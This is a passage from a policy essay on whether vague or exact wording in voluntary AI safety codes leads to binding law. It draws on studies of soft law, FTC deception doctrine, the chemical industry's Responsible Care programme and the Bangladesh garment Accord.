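Saving effort in drafting is a much weaker reason to use "adequate" in a voluntary code than in a law. A standard is easier to write than a rule because someone works out its content later, one case at a time. Courts did this for the Sherman Act, but nobody does it for a code that names no judge, so "adequate" is no clearer after fifty models than after the first. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules even where courts can interpret standards.

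A standard has another weakness when companies know more than officials do about what safeguards cost. Larkfield can exaggerate the cost of its stricter safeguards, which the regulator doesn't know, and present the cheap ones as adequate. It has less to gain from this once the limit is fixed.

### Does practice fill in the gaps?

Defenders of soft law reply that institutions other than courts can define loose norms and enforce them. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows the field's agreed standards, so ignoring those standards can hurt a biologist's career. Marchant adds that courts may hold a company liable for harm if it ignored principles its industry had accepted, and that insurers may refuse to cover such a company.

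Most AI codes had no such arrangement. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from the last three years. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even an internal committee or a set of indicators could qualify, which is probably why their figure is so much higher than the 6 per cent that AlgorithmWatch found when it looked for practical enforcement.

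Marchant concedes that about two thirds had no public mechanism for delivering what they promised. He also sees a problem specific to AI. Guidelines work best when companies gain from following them, for example by making their products compatible. But a company may lose profit by following a guideline against manipulating users, and no journal will reject its work if it doesn't comply.

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, compares two voluntary American texts that ended up very differently. One is the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2014, after an executive order the year before. In 2016, officials rearranged the yearly security audits of federal agencies to match the framework's five main functions. A second executive order, in 2017, gave agencies 90 days to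 report on how they were applying it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave organisations a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security followed a recognised standard such as this one.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began in 2012 as seven broad rights over personal data, and President Obama said he would work with Congress to make them law. The administration published a draft bill in 2015, but nobody in Congress sponsored it. Industry thought it would hinder innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

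Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The White House controls agencies' budgets and can set conditions for contractors, but it had no similar power over every company that collects personal data. She thinks the government's spending on AI gives it similar leverage today. Her account is convincing, but it implies that the wording hardly mattered. The security framework also supplied a shared technical vocabulary and a structure that auditors could use, which the seven rights did not. Even so, the framework became only partly binding, because it was never made compulsory for private infrastructure companies in general.

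### The case that vague codes get in the way

Hagendorff, citing the law professor Ryan Calo, holds that companies that write their own ethics guidelines continually discourage efforts to create binding law by suggesting to legislators that self-governance is enough. He adds that companies can use ethics to calm public criticism while continuing the practices that drew it, and can answer calls for regulation by pointing to their membership of bodies such as the Partnership on AI. He doesn't count bills that failed for this reason, so his claim is more a plausible account of motives than a measured effect.

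Better evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand regulation. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. The effort was either deep (packaging with 70 per cent recycled content) or shallow (30 per cent), and either all or half of the companies took part.

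Relatively modest voluntary efforts reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of the possible political effects. The side that wanted regulation won in 68 per cent of cases when there was no voluntary effort, 16 per cent when every company joined a shallow effort, and 4 per cent when every company joined a deep one. So an industry could get most of the political benefit from a weak promise if every company made it.

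The comparison with AI is uncomfortable because governments have tried to get all the leading developers to sign the same texts. But a promise of 30 per cent recycled content is weak without being vague, since anyone who knows what a bottle contains can tell whether the company kept its promise. The experiments therefore support the claim that modest promises can reduce demand for legislation, but they don't show whether vague promises reduce it more or less than exact ones. People might recognise that "appropriate packaging" commits a company to little, or they might imagine something generous. The experiments also measured changes in survey answers about plastic, which are limited evidence of how Congress would vote on AI.

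Delay isn't always a loss, either. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. If Larkfield voluntarily does what a law would have required, the public gets the benefit without paying for inspectors. But when promises are vague, nobody can tell whether the public is getting that benefit during the delay.

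Companies sometimes use voluntary action to bring about regulation. The Cato Institute's *Green firms bearing gifts* contrasts the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which used environmental improvements to discourage new rules, with DuPont, which used them to encourage rules that would raise its rivals' costs. An AI company that already pays for expensive tests has a similar reason to want a law that makes its competitors pay for them too. It would benefit from exact wording, because a competitor could satisfy a vague law cheaply.

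*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), a study of international agreements, gives the most useful account of when to expect each outcome. It accepts that governments often use soft law to prepare or fill out hard law, especially when powerful states want the same thing. But when those states disagree about who should gain and who should lose, they use soft law and hard law against each other. In the paper's main example, the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, each side promoted its views in whichever international bodies suited it. Some states and other actors promote new provisions to blur and undermine existing ones. If the same holds for companies, a loose code could well lead to law on subjects where they have little to lose, but might keep law away from subjects that threaten their business.

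*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* warns that a company's public promise can give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. That illusion hinders binding rules only if someone believes it. Vague texts sometimes prompt calls for binding rules instead. Liu notes that after President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models, policy advocates immediately called on Congress to make the review compulsory.

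Legislators do copy weak definitions from voluntary codes, as critics say, but they were putting loose words into statutes long before AI companies offered any. "Reasonable," for example, is common in English and American law. Copying is more serious when a statute also keeps a code's practice of letting the company decide what its promise means. A court can interpret "reasonable" in a way the company dislikes, but it can't easily do the same with a limit that the law tells the company to set for itself.

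### Why a company's lawyer prefers the vaguer sentence

US law gives companies a reason to stay vague even when they intend to behave well. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policy since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Vague boasts, such as "the best coffee in town", are usually allowed as puffery because reasonable customers don't treat them as statements of fact.

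Suppose Larkfield ran its full set of hacking exercises on 49 of its 50 models and forgot the last one, a small coding assistant. The table shows the test applied to two sentences from Larkfield's website.

| Question | "Larkfield is deeply committed to responsible testing." | "Larkfield runs 200 hacking exercises on every model before release." |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a claim of fact? | barely: it implies some testing, but no particular amount | yes, and one missed model makes it false |
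| Would it mislead a reasonable customer? | probably not, since Larkfield does test | yes, a customer who bought the coding assistant |
| Is it material? | hard to show | probably, because the commission presumes that express claims are |
| Likely result | puffery | deception |

A rival that asked each of its models only ten questions could safely publish the first sentence. Larkfield did far more testing but would be in more trouble because it said exactly what it did. Its lawyer would probably suggest "generally runs" or "aims to run", and either phrase would make the promise much harder to test.

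Two cases suggest that companies are easier to hold to specific claims than to vague ones. In 2014, Snapchat settled Federal Trade Commission charges over its claim that messages disappeared for ever. That claim could be checked, and it was false because recipients had several ways to save the messages. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected Hewlett-Packard shareholders' argument that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered such a code "inherently aspirational". That case concerned securities law, but a lawyer drafting an AI code would still conclude that vague wording is legally safer.

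The protection has limits. If Larkfield had tested nothing at all, even the first sentence might be deceptive, because it implies some testing. Precision also has commercial value, since a bank choosing between two models may trust the company that publishes figures. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The legal risk of an exact promise is therefore moderate, but it grows where a state adds its own penalties, as California does for materially false statements about compliance with a safety framework.

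Legislators could reverse this incentive. The state laws that Liu describes give organisations a defence in court if they adopt a recognised security standard. In a newer article, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant proposes that states treat private AI standards similarly. Companies would then have a legal reason to make specific commitments. But the standard would have to be exact enough to check, or companies could get the protection by making another promise to be responsible.

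### Chemicals: a detailed code without sanctions

Other industries have had longer to find out what their codes achieve. The US chemical industry's association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the programme as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Members had to adopt codes of management practice for areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. For its first decade, the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members who fell short.

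King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the toxic releases that US factories have to report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is, for roughly 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Big plants release more than small ones, so they compared each plant with what they would expect for its size and line of business. If similar plants typically release 100 tonnes, one that releases 120 is dirtier than its peers, even if a huge refinery nearby releases 1,000. They then tracked how members and non-members changed over time.

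King and Lenox found evidence that the members improved more slowly than the other firms, and that dirtier firms had been more likely to join. They attributed this to opportunism. A firm with a bad record gains the most from the reputation that membership brings, and if nobody penalises it for doing nothing, it can keep that benefit without spending money on improvements. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

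Firms weren't randomly assigned to Responsible Care, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the figures don't capture, and the study doesn't prove that membership slowed their improvement. The study also tested a programme that lacked penalties rather than one with vague wording. Responsible Care's codes listed more than a hundred practices, far more detail than most AI principles contain. If anything, that makes the result more discouraging, because it suggests that detail alone doesn't change what companies do.

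Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, checked by third parties. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. He thinks that programmes work when activists or the threat of regulation can discipline members, and when someone impartial judges whether they comply.

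### Garments: exact duties and an arbitrator

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of its factories under a European business association's voluntary code, but the audits didn't cover the building's structure, so a factory could pass even if the building was unsafe.

Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, covering over 1,600 factories. Signing was voluntary, but the accord was binding on those who signed. Independent engineers inspected the factories against set standards and published their reports, with a deadline for each repair. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to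 make them. If a brand broke these terms, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision.

The Accord does well on all seven questions used for AI commitments. The first round of inspections covered about 1,100 factories, and the engineers found more than 80,000 hazards. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had repaired more than four fifths of the hazards from their initial inspections. The unions also enforced the agreement by bringing arbitration cases against two brands in 2016. One brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it to pay for repairs.

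Legal enforcement may not explain all of the improvement. A rival group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, ran its own programme, which inspected factories and published results but gave unions no comparable right to enforce it. The group reported repairing more than 90 per cent of the hazards in its factories by 2018. It had fewer factories and reported on its own work, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But both programmes had engineers, written standards and deadlines. The garment record is therefore good evidence that exact, inspected duties work, but weaker evidence that arbitration made the difference.

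Buildings are also easier to judge than AI models. Engineers had known for decades before the collapse how much weight a column can carry. AI developers could copy the Accord's inspectors and deadlines today, but those inspectors would have no equally well-established safe limit for a model's hacking ability. The proposal to limit AI by its perplexity shows the danger of choosing an exact number that measures the wrong thing.

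### Both arguments against the AI record

Loosely worded AI texts did attract signatures that tighter ones did not. Fewer than half of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the whole of the EU code. But the EU code has legal consequences as well as more exact wording, so the difference doesn't show how many companies the wording alone deterred.

Vague terms have held up less well than their defenders would expect. Within months of the first White House commitments, readers could reasonably disagree about which models were beyond the "current industry frontier". California's exact threshold will probably need revision too, but until then companies know whether it applies to them. OpenAI's framework combined broad phrases with defined levels, and the company still decided to rewrite it.

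The history of safety frameworks best supports the claim that practice fills in the gaps. Companies had time to try out different versions before the EU and California made the frameworks a legal duty, and Wang and colleagues also credit voluntary measures with this advantage. However, the part of the Seoul text that was most fully carried into law was its most testable promise, to publish a document by a set date. The Seoul promise to "continually invest" in safety has not become law in the same way. Incident reporting is a better example of vague wording leading to precise rules, since the loose wording of the G7's code did give way to legal deadlines.

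The legal limits on how dangerous a model may be are nearly as vague as those in the codes. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's account fairly well. A reporting deadline is a small burden on every developer, but a fixed ceiling on danger could stop the leading company from selling its best product, so companies have much more reason to resist it. The vagueness also fits Kaplow's account, because nobody yet knows where the ceiling should be and finding out would be expensive. We can't tell from the wording of the laws which explanation matters more.

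The EU's experience fits poorly with the claim that codes persuade legislators to do nothing. The Commission's experts published voluntary guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act's introductory text refers to the guidelines. California and New York also legislated after the largest developers had made promises in Washington and Seoul. Congress fits the claim better, since it still had no general law on frontier AI when the White House collected its second set of promises. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and the president opposed AI legislation, so the promises may not explain its inaction.

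None of this shows what would have happened without the codes. If the companies had made no promises in 2023, Congress might have passed a strict law in 2024, or it might have been just as divided and left them with no public commitments.

Comparing places doesn't solve the problem, because no major government made its choices in a world without AI codes. The largest developers made their promises internationally, and lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento could read the same documents. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also increased demand for both codes and laws. Companies are more willing to make promises when they expect regulation, so a code that comes shortly before a law may be a sign that the law was already on its way. There are too few legislatures to separate these influences statistically.

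Researchers could still narrow the question by repeating the packaging experiment with AI. They could show some legislators an exact promise, others a vague promise that sounds about as strong, and others no promise, then ask each group about a bill. They could also trace individual clauses through successive drafts, and read the letters that companies sent to the drafters, to see who proposed each use of "appropriate" and what wording it replaced.
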